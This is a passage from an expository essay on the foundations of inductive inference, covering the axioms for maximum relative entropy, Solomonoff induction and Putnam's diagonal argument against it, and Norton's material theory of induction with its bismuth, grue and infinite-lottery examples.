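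The first is locality. If we learn only that face 2 of a die is twice as probable as face 1, we have no reason to change the relative probabilities of faces 4, 5 and 6. For this to hold for any information about any of the faces, the effect on S of a small change in one probability must not depend on the others. S is therefore a sum of separate terms, one for each outcome.

The next requirement, coordinate invariance, matters for continuous quantities. One can describe a droplet's size by its radius or its volume, and the choice carries no information about the droplet. But it changes the probability density, because equal steps in radius are not equal steps in volume. Dividing p by another density m removes this distortion, since both change by the same factor. Each term of S must then have the form m × Φ(p/m), with m and the function Φ still to be found. Applying locality a second time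 determines m. If there is no new information, the posterior should equal the prior, so m must be the prior q.

Caticha used subsystem independence to fix Φ. Suppose we consider two dice independent, and we learn the expected score of each but nothing that connects them. Updating our probabilities for each die separately should give the same result as updating them for both together. When we update separately, the ratio p/q for a pair of faces is the product of the ratios for the two dice. In the joint calculation, the maximum requires the slope of Φ at that product to equal the sum of two quantities, one for each die. The slope must therefore turn products into sums, as a logarithm does. This leads to Φ(y) = −y log y, apart from constants that don't affect the ranking, and hence to the relative entropy, −Σ p log(p/q).

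*Entropic Inference* (2010) says that without independence "science is not possible", and it is hard to see how anyone could study one system if learning about it always changed their beliefs about every other. But Caticha himself found an alternative third axiom that leads to a different entropy.

In response, *Updating Probabilities* (Caticha and Giffin, 2006) replaced the third axiom with a weaker one. The new axiom applies only to systems that we know to be independent, and that knowledge enters the problem as a further constraint. This axiom is harder to dispute, but it leaves a family of entropies, one for each value of a number η, with the relative entropy at η = 0. The philosopher of physics Jos Uffink had already shown that Shore and Johnson's axioms also allow such a family.

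Caticha and Giffin first argued that η must be the same everywhere. If a system on Earth and an independent system in a distant galaxy required different values, no single value would work for an inference about both together. They then used experience to choose the value, since the successes of statistical mechanics all correspond to η = 0. Their case therefore rests partly on physics, although the rule is also meant to apply to medicine and elections. Their argument for a universal value also assumes that some general rule of this form exists.

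A year later Caticha found an argument that needs no physics. For a large number of independent, identical systems, we can work out the expected frequencies from the laws of large numbers, and they agree with the entropy rule only if η is 0. If η is 1, for example, the rule gives Jaynes's die the probabilities that rise in equal steps from 0.024 to 0.310. In a thousand tosses, the number of sequences with frequencies close to these is tens of millions of times smaller than the number with frequencies close to Jaynes's solution. Caticha concedes that the argument is less compelling for singular events, where a large collection of identical cases would be artificial. It is still the better of the two arguments, because it counts against the rivals in a case where we can check the answer.

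Trésor, van de Laar and de Vries (2026), in *Reformulation Invariance and the Axiomatic Foundations of Inference*, start from the requirement that equivalent formulations of a problem must lead to the same answer. Their example is a building in which one wants to infer how many people are in each room. Learning that there are five people on the first floor should not change the estimate for the other floors, and information about whole floors should lead to the same floor totals whether or not the description mentions rooms. They prove that the method must then minimise some measure of distance from a prior, but a broad family of measures qualifies. Requiring that totals and their distribution be handled independently narrows the family. They need a further condition, concerning expected values, to single out relative entropy. These extra conditions may be reasonable, but they go beyond the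 initial demand for consistency.

### Conditioning as a special case

The urns show how maximum entropy reproduces Bayes' rule, a result that Caticha and Giffin credit to earlier work by P. M. Williams. Before the draw there are four possibilities: urn A and white (3/8), urn A and black (1/8), urn B and white (1/8), and urn B and black (3/8). The draw is white, so the constraint is that the two white possibilities have a total probability of 1. Infinitely many distributions satisfy it, including one that gives each urn a probability of one half. But nothing in the observation affects the three-to-one ratio between A and B among the white possibilities, and the distribution with the greatest relative entropy preserves it. Urn A gets 0.75, just as it does by conditioning. (The relative entropy is −0.69, against −0.84 for the even split.)

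The same calculation covers an uncertain observation. Suppose the light is poor and, after looking, the observer gives white a probability of 0.8. The maximum entropy method keeps the probability of each urn given each colour and changes only the probabilities of the colours. The new probability of urn A is 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.65. Philosophers call this Jeffrey's rule, after Richard Jeffrey. Ordinary conditioning is the case in which the observer is certain of the colour.

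The method also works when one learns only the expected value of a measured quantity, which is too little for either Bayes' rule or Jeffrey's. Giffin combined data and expected values in a single calculation, so the customer who knows the factory's ratio for its loaded dice and has also tossed one of them can use both pieces of information at once. In this view, Bayes' rule allows any prior but handles mainly data, Jaynes's original method handles constraints but does not allow an arbitrary prior, and maximising relative entropy handles both data and constraints with any prior. This is why Giffin calls it the universal method for inference.

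The claim depends on what counts as information. Caticha defines information as "whatever constrains rational beliefs" and represents it by the set of posteriors that remain acceptable. The method can at least take any such information as input. Jaynes was more guarded and restricted the method to what he called testable information, which any proposed distribution can be checked against. "There is at least a 90-percent probability that θ > 10" is testable. His example of information that isn't testable was the news that Jones was very pleased at the suggestion that θ might be greater than 100. Someone who trusts Jones's judgment has learned something about θ, but has to decide what constraint it amounts to before applying the method.

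### The record in physics

Statistical mechanics, which explains the behaviour of matter in bulk from that of its particles, provides the strongest evidence that the method works. A litre of gas has too many particles for anyone to know its exact state. Boltzmann assigned equal probability to every state with given values of measurable quantities such as the energy. According to the notebook *Maximum Entropy Methods (MaxEnt)*, Gibbs fixed only the expected values of these quantities and maximised the entropy. The result has the same form as Jaynes's die. If a system's energy levels are evenly spaced, each step up multiplies the probability of a state by the same factor, which here is below 1, and the multiplier corresponds to the temperature.

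Gibbs gave no clear reason for maximising this particular quantity, and physicists disputed his procedure for about sixty years. In 1957 Jaynes, drawing on Shannon's theorem, proposed that Gibbs had been using a general method of inference. The procedure's predictions cover gases, liquids, solids and plasmas, and Caticha and Giffin know of no exception among systems in or near thermal equilibrium.

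Much of this success comes from the huge number of particles. Jaynes also applied the method to a single impurity atom in a crystal, using an average from earlier X-ray experiments. He estimated the chance that the atom would reflect a neutron at 0.48, with a standard deviation of 0.35, and remarked that no accurate estimate was possible from so little information. In statistical mechanics, the relative spread is typically about one part in a trillion. The method can be equally well justified in both problems and still be of little use for the single atom.

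The method has also failed in physics. By 1900, physicists knew that Gibbs's procedure, applied to the classical laws of motion, gave wrong values for quantities such as heat capacities, and that real systems always had less entropy than it predicted. The missing constraint was that energy comes in discrete levels, which became a basic part of quantum theory. Jaynes concluded that the method is most useful when its predictions fail, because the error points to a constraint that nobody has noticed. This is a fair account of the history, but if one can always blame a failure on a missing constraint, the successes are evidence for the method and the physical assumptions together. They are weaker evidence of how well the method would work in a field where nobody knows which constraints matter.

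Caticha makes a related point about the expected energy, which physicists hardly ever know. They calculate as though they knew it, leave the temperature as an unknown in the formula, and then measure the temperature with a thermometer. In Caticha's view, the expected energy belongs in the calculation because it is the relevant quantity, whether or not anyone knows its value. Deciding that it is relevant takes knowledge of physics, which maximising entropy cannot supply.

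### Entropy as a norm for belief

The philosopher Jon Williamson applies the idea to rational belief in general. *Many Retrocausal Worlds* (2025) describes his objective Bayesianism as the view that a person should calibrate degrees of belief to the evidence and otherwise be as equivocal as possible among the alternatives. Maximum entropy gives "as equivocal as possible" a precise meaning. If the evidence shows only that the probability of rain is between 0.7 and 0.9, the person should believe in rain to degree 0.7, the permitted value closest to an even chance.

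Caticha's method lets people with different priors reach different conclusions, but Williamson's norm does not allow a personal prior, so people who have the same evidence and distinguish the same possibilities should agree. This is closer to what Jaynes wanted for his robots, but it makes the conclusions depend more on the list of possibilities. *Many Retrocausal Worlds* warns that equivocation can be "a dangerous business" for someone who does not know the relevant physical symmetries.

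## The case for predicting with every possible program

All the methods so far depend on a list of possibilities. The observer who considered only two urns could never discover that the balls came from a third, and under Williamson's norm a person spreads belief over whatever possibilities they happen to distinguish. Ray Solomonoff wanted a list that included every pattern a computer could generate. Solomonoff (1964), in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, derived prior probabilities from the lengths of computer programs. He treated every inductive problem as the task of assigning a probability to each possible next symbol in a long sequence. The symbols are usually 0 and 1, which might stand for dry and rainy days. Sterkenburg (2016), in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*, quotes Solomonoff's aim of finding a method "at least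 as good as any other that may be proposed".

### Mixing a few predictors

A predictor is any rule that turns the bits seen so far into a probability for the next bit. Suppose we have three. The first always gives 0 and 1 a probability of 1/2 each. The second always gives 1 a probability of 0.9. The third gives a probability of 0.9 to whichever bit continues the alternation 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. We don't know which to trust, so we give them weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 and forecast with the weighted average. For the first bit, this gives 1 a probability of 0.7.

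After each bit, we update the weights by conditioning, as we did with the urns, but with predictors in place of hypotheses. If the bits do alternate, the weights change as follows.

| Predictor | At the start | After 1 | After 1, 0 | After ten bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.006 |
| Mostly 1s | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.06 | 0.00002 |
| Alternating | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.58 | 0.994 |

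The mixture's regret is its loss minus that of the right predictor, which we would have used had we known it from the start. We use the logarithmic loss from the die example, now to base 2, so giving the actual outcome a probability of 1/2 adds one bit of loss and giving it 1/4 adds two. Over the ten bits, the alternating predictor loses 1.52 bits and the mixture loses 3.51, so the regret is 1.99 bits.

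That regret could never have exceeded 2, however long the sequence. To see why, multiply together the probabilities that predictor i gave to each bit in turn. The product, Pᵢ(x), is the probability it gave to the whole sequence x, and its total loss is −log₂ Pᵢ(x). The mixture's probability for the whole sequence is the weighted sum of these products, so it is at least as large as any single term, wᵢ × Pᵢ(x). Taking minus the logarithm of both sides gives

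loss of the mixture − loss of predictor i ≤ −log₂ wᵢ.

A weight of 1/4 thus adds at most 2 bits to the loss, and a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ adds at most 100. Someone who always answers 1/2 loses a million bits on a sequence of a million bits, so an extra 100 is small, even though the right predictor started with a very low weight. The bound holds for every sequence, and the proof requires no assumptions about where the bits come from.

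The bound limits only the total regret, however. A regret of 100 bits could come from a hundred early forecasts of 1/2 where the best predictor was certain, or from a few confident mistakes much later. On some sequences, the forecasts of a predictor in the pool approach the correct bits but the mixture's do not. The mixture therefore lacks a stronger guarantee that, as Sterkenburg (2026) points out in *Solomonoff Induction*, one might hope for.

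### From three predictors to all programs

The derivation also holds for an infinite pool, as long as the weights add up to no more than 1. Solomonoff proposed including a predictor for every program and halving its weight for each extra bit in the program's length. These weights add up to no more than 1 if no program is the beginning of another. A predictor with a 100-bit program gets a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, so the mixture loses at most 100 bits more than that predictor does.

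There is an equivalent way to describe the mixture. Take a universal machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, and feed it the results of fair coin tosses as its program. Let M(x) be the probability that its output begins with the sequence x. A particular program of n bits comes up with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so

M(x) = the sum of 2^(−length of p)

over the programs p that make the machine print x, where a program counts only up to the point at which x is complete. The probability that 1 comes next is M(x followed by 1) / M(x). A sequence therefore gains probability from having short programs and from having many of them.

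*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth 2022) illustrates this with a run of zeros. In Python, a program that prints 0 forever takes two lines. One that prints ten 0s and then 1s forever needs a counter and several more lines. After ten 0s, both programs fit the data, but the shorter one has more weight.

In theory, this mixture predicts impressively well. If a program could compute the sequence exactly, the mixture makes at most a fixed multiple of the length of the shortest such program in wrong guesses. If the sequence is random but a program could compute its probabilities, the mixture's forecasts approach those probabilities with probability 1. The mixture would have worked well for the observer with two urns, since "half white, half black" has a very short program.

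### Putnam's diagonal argument

In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam published an argument that no such method can exist. He was arguing against Rudolf Carnap, who hoped to find a formal measure of how strongly evidence confirms a hypothesis. Putnam required any such measure to eventually pick up every computable pattern, because human scientists would, and to be computable itself, because otherwise nobody could apply it.

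The two requirements conflict. Take any computable predictor and build a sequence against it, one bit at a time:

- ask the predictor for the probability that the next bit is 1;
- if the answer is below 1/2, make the next bit 1;
- otherwise, make it 0.

For example, a rule that goes back to Laplace gives 1 a probability of (number of 1s so far + 1) / (number of bits so far + 2). This probability starts at 1/2, so the first bit is 0. It then falls to 1/3, so the second bit is 1. That brings it back to 1/2, so the third bit is 0. The sequence alternates 0, 1, 0, 1 forever, an obvious pattern that the rule never learns.

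A more sophisticated predictor produces a more complicated sequence, but the argument is the same. The predictor never assigns a probability above 1/2 to the bit that comes up, so its loss is at least one bit at every step. Yet the sequence is computable, because a program can generate it by running the predictor and doing the opposite. That program predicts the sequence perfectly, so the predictor's regret against it grows without limit.

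Adding the program to the mixture does not help, because the enlarged mixture is another computable predictor, and the same procedure builds a new sequence that it fails to predict. A mixture over all computable predictors therefore cannot itself be computable, because no program can list exactly those predictors. A predictor must always produce an answer, and Alan Turing showed that no program can tell in general whether another program will ever finish. Any program that lists all the usable predictors must also list some that never finish.

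Putnam thought that scientists escape the problem by working with hypotheses as people propose them, always using the earliest one that still fits the data. Sterkenburg replies that this only moves the difficulty to the stream of proposals, which would itself be incomputable if it eventually included every computable hypothesis. If Putnam's method is allowed to use such a stream, then so is a probabilistic mixture. Putnam's argument therefore applies to all methods, probabilistic or not.

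### The attempted escape

Solomonoff knew that a mixture over computable predictors was incomputable, and he also proposed other versions. Around 1970 the Soviet mathematician Leonid Levin made the idea rigorous. The two got around the problem of incomputability by including programs that hang.

A program might print 1, 0 and then compute forever without printing more. We can list all programs if we don't insist on weeding out ones like this. But then some of the probability that the output begins with 1, 0 belongs to programs that never print a third bit, so the probabilities of 0 and 1 as the third bit add up to less than 1. Mathematicians call such an assignment of probabilities a semimeasure. As Neth observes, de Finetti's bookmaker could profit from anyone who bet at prices based on these probabilities, though one can rescale the probabilities to prevent this.

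M is also semi-computable, meaning that a program can approach M(x) from below. It runs all programs side by side and adds 2^(−length) to its estimate each time one of them prints x. The estimate never falls and gets as close to M(x) as we like, but we never know how far below it still is. The mixture of all semi-computable semimeasures is also a semi-computable semimeasure. Unlike the class of computable predictors, this class therefore has a member whose regret against every other member is bounded, which seems to defeat Putnam's argument.

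Sterkenburg shows that the predictor's forecasts are not semi-computable, even though M is. A forecast is a ratio, M(x followed by 1) / M(x), and when the estimates of both terms are rising, their ratio can go up or down. Suppose the forecasts were semi-computable. We could then write a program that prints 1s until it finds, by estimating from below, that the predictor gives another 1 a probability above 1/2. This must happen eventually, because a sequence of only 1s is computable and the predictor would have to learn it. The program then prints a 0, goes back to printing 1s until the forecast again passes 1/2, prints another 0, and so on. (An estimate from below never falls, so the program can rely on it once it passes 1/2.) The resulting sequence is computable, so the predictor should learn it, but it puts more than half its probability on the wrong bit again and again.

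The forecasts are therefore only limit-computable. A program can produce a series of estimates that eventually settles on the right value, but any estimate may be worse than the one before. If every limit-computable rule counts as a method, the mixture has to compete with all of them, and Putnam's original construction defeats any member of that larger class. Sterkenburg finds that the same happens at every further level of incomputability.

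In practice, someone who needs a forecast by tomorrow has to stop improving the estimate at some point. If a program decides when to stop, the whole procedure is a computable predictor, and it fails on some computable sequence. If no program could decide, it is hard to see how a person would follow the procedure. Sterkenburg concludes that "there can be no universal prediction method", which seems right for any method one could carry out. M remains well defined as an ideal, but there is less reason to prefer it to the simpler mixture of computable predictors, which is also incomputable but has probabilities that add up to 1.

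### Which machine?

Even someone with unlimited computing power would need to choose a universal machine, in effect a programming language, and the length of a program depends on the language. Neth contrasts a "natural" machine with a "gruesome" one. The second name alludes to Nelson Goodman's word "grue", which describes emeralds that are either already observed and green or not yet observed and blue. Every emerald seen so far is both green and grue. In a language with a short command for "ten 0s, then 1s forever" and no short way to write "0 forever", Solomonoff's formula can give a 1 a higher probability than a 0 after ten 0s.

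The standard answer is the invariance theorem. Any universal machine can imitate any other using a fixed program, so changing machines changes the length of the shortest program for a sequence by at most a constant. If the translation takes 200 bits, predictions on one machine lose at most 200 bits more than on the other, however long the sequence. But one may have only 200 bits of data. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, note that if the shortest program for a sequence is longer than the number of predictions one needs to make, the theory does not rule out getting them all wrong.

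In *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), Samuel Rathmanner and Marcus Hutter grant that for any short sequence and any continuation, some machine will predict that continuation. They recommend putting prior knowledge in front of the data, in the extreme case all of science, so that the sequence is no longer short. This works if one chooses the machine before adding the knowledge. But the longer sequence is still finite, so for any continuation of it, some machine will predict that continuation too.

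Other proposals fare little better:

- *Realism about the external world* (2026) relies only on predictions that hold for every universal machine. That is safe, but the colour of the next emerald after a hundred green ones is not among them.
- Young (2026), in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, considers mixing over all universal machines and proves that the result is Solomonoff induction again. The choice of machine becomes a choice of weights for the machines.
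- In *Ultimate Intelligence Part I* (2015), Eray Özkural suggests using the universe itself as the machine, so that the complexity of a message is the volume of the smallest physical device that can compute it. Solomonoff had considered an objective machine but rejected it because it contained no prior information. He thought a subjective choice was desirable.

The choice of universal machine matters less with enough data, since Neth shows that the predictions based on any two of them converge with probability 1. But this guarantee doesn't extend to computable approximations, which are the usual reply to the problem that the ideal method can't be computed. By Putnam's argument, every such approximation gives probability zero to some computable sequence. Two approximations may rule out different sequences, and then they aren't guaranteed ever to agree. The same evidence may even drive their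 predictions as far apart as possible.

### Does it vindicate Occam's razor?

Advocates often present Solomonoff induction as a mathematical form of Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simpler explanations. The method gives shorter programs more weight, and it learns every computable pattern, but Sterkenburg doubts that the weighting explains the learning. The proof that the method learns these patterns requires only that every candidate have some weight above zero. One can define the same class of predictors by feeding the machine biased coin tosses, which breaks the link between a program's probability and its length, or by mixing the candidates with weights defined without reference to length.

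It is also hard to find a prior that doesn't favour simplicity in some sense. Any probability distribution has a code that gives shorter descriptions to more probable sequences, so a prior that makes grue emeralds probable also favours simplicity, in a language suited to grue. Some preference of this kind is unavoidable, because weights on infinitely many programs can add up to 1 only if all but finitely many are tiny, which means that very long programs must all have tiny weights. This doesn't determine how to rank two fairly short programs, which is what anyone choosing between green and grue needs to know.

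### Simplicity relative to what one already has

Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, accept most of this. They agree that "simple" can stand for almost any preference, and that every learner needs an inductive bias, since none beats another on average over all possible patterns. They propose asking which rival methods a person could actually obtain. A predictor whose code contains next year's sporting results would be excellent, but a method doesn't need to match it, because nobody could obtain that code in advance.

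They measure how accessible a piece of information is by the length of the shortest instruction that retrieves it. The text of *Hamlet* is long, but a computer with internet access can fetch it with one short command, and someone who has memorised the play needs only the title. Accessibility therefore depends on what one already has, which they call the information vantage point. In the mathematics, this is an extra tape, q, that the universal machine can read at any time and that might hold a copy of the World Wide Web. M^q(x) is the probability that the machine prints x when its program is generated by coin tosses and it can read q.

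Now consider a rival predictor with code p. How much does p contain about the data x, beyond what is in q? The answer is the extent to which access to p would raise the probability of x:

MI^q(p : x) = log₂ [ M^(p,q)(x) / M^q(x) ],

where M^(p,q) has access to both p and q. If having p makes the data about a thousand times more probable, p contains about 10 bits of information about them. The theorem states that for any data x, any rival p and any background q,

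loss of M^q on x − loss of the rival on x ≤ MI^q(p : x) + c,

where c depends only on the universal machine. In words, a rival can outdo the mixture only by as much as its code already contained about the data. (A sharper version subtracts the information that q contains about x and p lacks.)

A machine that can read p can imitate the rival with a fixed overhead, so M^(p,q)(x) is at least a constant times the rival's probability for x. Dividing by M^q(x) and taking logarithms gives the bound.

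The new bound improves on the older one, which depended on the length of the rival's program. If a rival's program contains a million random bits unrelated to the data, the older bound allows it a lead of a million bits, but the new bound allows almost none because MI is close to zero. Ebtekar and colleagues also prove that a program of r bits, even with the help of coin tosses, produces code with on average no more than r bits of new information about the data, plus a constant. If human inventors are computational processes, they can't reliably write a much better predictor from the same background knowledge.

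They acknowledge that the theorem has limits. M^q is as incomputable as M, and the bound applies only to logarithmic loss, which rewards hedging. If we count wrong guesses instead, Putnam's construction yields a sequence on which the mixture's best guess is wrong every time, while one of the rules "always 0" and "always 1" is right at least half the time. No program could generate that sequence, even with access to q, so this failure may not matter much in practice.

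### Has the bias been justified?

The theorem gives a reason for the weighting without assuming that the world is simple. According to the theorem, no method within reach would have done much better than M^q, whatever happens. That is a good reason for someone who has to predict anyway to want M^q, but, as Ebtekar and colleagues say, it does not show that M^q will predict well.

But the choice of q has mostly replaced the choice of machine. They note that when the background is finite, one can build it into the machine, and M^q is then ordinary Solomonoff induction on a different machine. Relying on q is progress in one respect, because people don't choose what they already know the way a theorist chooses a programming language. Still, two people with different backgrounds may make opposite forecasts about the next emerald, and the theorem holds for both. The constant c can also make the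 theorem's guarantee weak over a short run.

"Within reach" is also generous because it allows unlimited computing time, so Ebtekar and colleagues suggest that perhaps even Plato could have discovered the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The theorem uses a method that nobody can run to set a ceiling on the performance of methods people might use, but it doesn't show which of them comes closest. Sterkenburg had already objected that any computable method counts as an approximation to Solomonoff induction on some machine, so the advice to approximate it gives almost no guidance. Ebtekar and colleagues describe a more specific approximation, which runs all programs at once and gives those that begin with a particular n bits a combined 2⁻ⁿ share of the time. It competes with every rival that is both short and fast, but the extra running time grows exponentially with the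 length of the rival's program.

One of their own examples shows how much still depends on judgement. Suppose someone has seen a long run of 0s. If the next bit continues the same sequence, the probability of a 1 shrinks towards zero as the run gets longer. If the reasoner instead puts the 0s into the background q and starts a new sequence, the probability of a 1 never falls below some fixed positive amount, however many 0s there were. The reasoner has to decide whether the new case belongs with the old ones, because the formula does not determine this.

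## The case that good inferences rest on local facts

After a long run of 0s, someone using Solomonoff's formula still has to judge whether the next bit belongs to the same sequence. John Norton thinks every inductive method leaves judgements like this to its user, who can make them well only by knowing the subject matter. According to his material theory of induction, an inductive inference is good because of some fact about its domain, and no rule of inference works in every domain.

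### Bismuth, wax and radium

In *A Material Theory of Induction*, Norton (2003) compares two arguments. Some samples of bismuth melt at 271°C, so all samples of bismuth do. Some samples of wax melt at 91°C, so all samples of wax do. Both have the form "some A's are B's, therefore all A's are B's", which philosophers call enumerative induction. A chemist will accept the first argument after measuring a few samples, but nobody should accept the second.

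The difference is that bismuth is an element, and samples of an element generally share their physical properties, though sulphur has several forms with different melting points. "Wax" refers to various mixtures of hydrocarbons, which need not melt at the same temperature. Norton calls the fact that warrants an inference its material postulate.

Restricting the rule to uniform classes would not repair it. Samples of bismuth differ in shape and location, and they need to be alike only in whatever determines the melting point. To say what that is, we have to mention facts about bismuth. Without them, "uniform" means little more than "such that the rule works". John Stuart Mill's axiom that the course of nature is uniform has the same defect, since nature is uniform in some respects and not in others. Bertrand Russell's postulate was more specific, but it rules out action at a distance. As Norton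 remarks, induction would then be impossible in any universe where distant bodies act on one another directly.

Norton's other main example is radium chloride. In the early twentieth century, Marie Curie inferred from a tiny sample that all radium chloride has the same crystal form as barium chloride. Norton (2020), in *Author's responses*, points out that the sample also fitted many other descriptions, such as being in Paris and having been prepared by Curie. Chemists knew to generalise the crystal form because more than a century of work on crystals had shown that a crystalline substance generally has one characteristic form. Some risk remained, since a different temperature or rate of evaporation might have produced different crystals.

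Goodman's "grue", which was a problem for Solomonoff's method, also shows that the form of an inductive argument does little to determine whether the argument is good. An emerald is grue if someone examines it before 2050 and finds it green, or if nobody examines it before then and it is blue. Enumerative induction from the emeralds seen so far supports "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, although the two hypotheses imply different colors for every emerald that nobody examines before 2050.

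Whether the definition of a colour word mentions a date depends on which words we start with, so the date in the definition of "grue" is not a good reason to exclude it. If we define "bleen" by exchanging blue and green in that definition, someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would define "green" as "grue if examined before 2050, and otherwise bleen". The philosopher W. V. Quine suggested that green is a natural kind and grue is not. Norton replies that there is no universal account of natural kinds, and that scientists find out what the kinds are from their best theories. Emeralds get their colour from traces of chromium or vanadium, which do not depend on when somebody first looks.

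As a compromise, Alan Baker proposed treating enumerative induction as a default that we may follow until we have a reason to stop. Norton objects that a default should work most of the time, whereas this rule nearly always leads to a false conclusion if we can apply it to any descriptions we like. It seems reliable only because the usual examples contain descriptions that someone has already chosen well.

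Norton argues that preferences for simplicity also rest on knowledge of the domain. Most people choose a straight line over a more complicated curve that fits the measurements equally well, but whether a law gives a straight line depends on which quantities one plots. The area of a square gives a curve when plotted against its side and a straight line when plotted against the square of its side. For a growing population, a scientist would prefer an exponential curve to a polynomial with six terms, even though the exponential has infinitely many terms when written as a polynomial. That preference reflects beliefs about how things grow. The same difficulty arose in choosing a programming language for Solomonoff's method, and Norton's answer is that the choice has to be based on what we know about the domain.

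This view explains why scientists spend so little time on general methods of inference. After Newton, astronomers could infer Neptune's existence from irregularities in Uranus's motion because they knew more about gravity. The view also suggests how to reduce the risk of error. It is hard to say how reliable enumerative induction is in general, but chemists can investigate whether the samples of an element are alike.

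### Where probability applies

Norton accepts the use of probabilities where the facts supply them. If a coin has a chance of 1/2 of landing heads, we should believe in heads to degree 1/2, and we can be almost certain of at least one head in ten tosses. But he objects to assuming in advance that every uncertainty can be treated this way.

His example of how much Bayes' rule leaves open is the hypothesis that all swans are white, starting at a probability of 0.5. Seeing one white swan raises that probability by an amount that depends on how common white swans would be if the hypothesis were false. If 99% of swans would still be white, the probability rises to only 0.503. If half would be, it rises to 0.67. We need facts about birds to choose between these figures. Norton (2024), in *The Large-Scale Structure of Inductive Inference*, extends the point to all calculi of induction that meet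 some minimal conditions, arguing that they all need inductive content from outside.

A Bayesian can accept all this and reply that the facts enter through the prior and the model. The disagreement is then over whether the answer should always be a probability. In a précis of the book, Norton (2025) gives the example of inferring from a sample to a population. Probabilities apply if every member had an equal chance of selection, but without a fact like that, the result may be an artefact of the calculation.

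### A lottery over every whole number

Norton's most detailed case against universal probability uses a lottery machine that picks one positive whole number without favouring any, so every number must have the same probability. If that probability is above 0, however slightly, then enough numbers will together have a probability greater than 1. If it is 0, the probabilities of all the numbers add up to 0, though one of them is certain to be picked. One way out is to give up countable additivity, the axiom that allows probabilities to be added across infinitely many separate outcomes.

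Norton's idea of fairness also rules that out. He argues that in a fair lottery, it cannot matter which ticket carries which number. We can therefore renumber the even-numbered tickets 4, 8, 12 and so on, and give the remaining numbers to the odd-numbered tickets. Because both groups are infinite, each ticket still has exactly one number and no number is left over. "Even" and "multiple of four" must then have the same chance, v. Similar renumberings show that "odd" and "even but not a multiple of four" also have chance v.

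If the even numbers, the odd numbers, the multiples of four and the remaining even numbers all have the same chance v, the sum rule leads to a contradiction. The even numbers consist of the multiples of four and the remaining even numbers, so v = v + v, and v must be 0. But the even and odd numbers together cover every outcome, so v + v = 1. No number satisfies both equations. In the logic that Norton proposes instead, these outcomes all have the same chance, but you can't find the chance of a combined outcome by adding.

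This has the strange consequence that "even" is no better a bet than "multiple of four", although "even" wins whenever "multiple of four" does and at other times too. Matthew Parker devised a rival logic in which "even" is more likely, but it cannot compare "even" with "odd". Norton thinks our intuitions come from finite lotteries, where even numbers win about twice as often as multiples of four in the long run. He argues that in the infinite lottery, the chance of exactly n even numbers in N draws is the same as the chance of exactly n multiples of four, so there is no reason to expect more of either.

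If fairness requires only that each number have the same chance, we can give each number probability 0, the even numbers 1/2 and the multiples of four 1/4, and the probabilities of finitely many mutually exclusive alternatives still add in the usual way. Norton would object that these values depend on the numbering. The example therefore shows that probability conflicts with a stronger form of fairness, which someone who wants to keep probability can reject.

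The first part of the problem does arise in science. In the steady-state theory of the universe, hydrogen atoms appeared at random and uniformly throughout infinite space, so infinitely many equal regions had the same chance of an atom appearing in them. A general method should handle such a theory even though it turned out to be false.

### No rule to justify

Norton takes Hume's circle to be a problem about justifying rules, where a second rule brought in to support the first needs a third to support it. The material theory has no universal rule to justify. A chemist defending the inference about bismuth cites the uniformity of elements, then the evidence for that uniformity, and so on. This is ordinary scientific work, whereas nobody actually defends one rule of induction by a second, and the second by a third.

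*Hume, Norton, and Induction Without Rules* (Kelly, 2010) connects this line of thought with earlier work by Samir Okasha. For any inductive rule, we can imagine a world with so much evidence of the rule's unreliability that it would be unreasonable to keep using it. No such evidence could count against a valid rule of deduction. This suggests that no inductive rule is reasonable in all circumstances. If people do not follow such rules, they also do not need the kind of sweeping assumption about the world that Hume attacks.

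But chemists learned by induction that elements are uniform. Worrall (2010), in *For universal rules, against induction*, argues that Norton's local inferences depend on general principles, and that having to support those principles brings back the usual problems. Worrall instead proposes a refined version of testing hypotheses by what they imply.

Kelly's version of the objection starts from the moment just before anyone had learned anything by induction. People then knew only what they had observed and what followed from it deductively. Norton had written that, to learn a fact by induction, one must already know the fact that warrants the inference. For the first inference, people could not have learned that warranting fact by induction. More observations would not have been enough either, since the warrant was supposed to take people beyond what they had observed. It seems, then, that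 nobody could ever have started learning by induction.

Norton says that facts warrant inferences whether or not the scientist is aware of them. Skeels, in *A Tale of Two Nortons*, objects that a defender of enumerative induction could then likewise say that the rule is fine wherever the world happens to suit it. The chemist would also still have to decide which inferences to make. Norton answers that whether an inference is good and whether people know it is good are separate questions. An inference is good if a true fact warrants it, and people know that it is good when they have learned that fact. He adds that anyone who defends a rule by citing facts has become a material theorist. This clears up the ambiguity, but Kelly's objection is about how people know that an inference is good.

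### An arch instead of a tower

Norton concedes in the 2024 book that Kelly and Worrall were right to find his first answer inadequate. He now argues that claims can support each other, as the two sides of an arch do, so support does not have to run upwards from observations to ever more general claims. For instance, archaeologists use objects dated from historical records to calibrate radiocarbon dating, and they use radiocarbon dating to check the historical dates.

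Norton allows an investigator to start from a warranting fact that is only a guess, as long as independent evidence for it turns up later. Until then, the hypothesis supports the inference as wooden scaffolding supports an unfinished arch. Ancient astronomers, for example, could not measure the distances of the planets directly, so in Ptolemy's system they calculated them by supposing that the planets' spheres were packed together without gaps. No independent support for this ever appeared. Copernicus's hypothesis that the planets go round the sun also let astronomers calculate the distances, and Newton's mechanics later supported that hypothesis. The first inductive inference therefore needs only a hypothesis, which answers Kelly's puzzle about how anyone could begin.

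The arch means that scientific support contains circles. Norton thinks that these do harm only if they lead to a contradiction or leave something undetermined, and that scientists know how to deal with both problems. For example, early chemists knew that water contains about eight times as much oxygen as hydrogen by weight. If its formula is HO, an oxygen atom weighs about 8 times as much as a hydrogen atom, and if it is H₂O, about 16 times. They needed the atomic weights to find the formula, and vice versa. They took over half a century to break the circle, using evidence such as the densities of gases.

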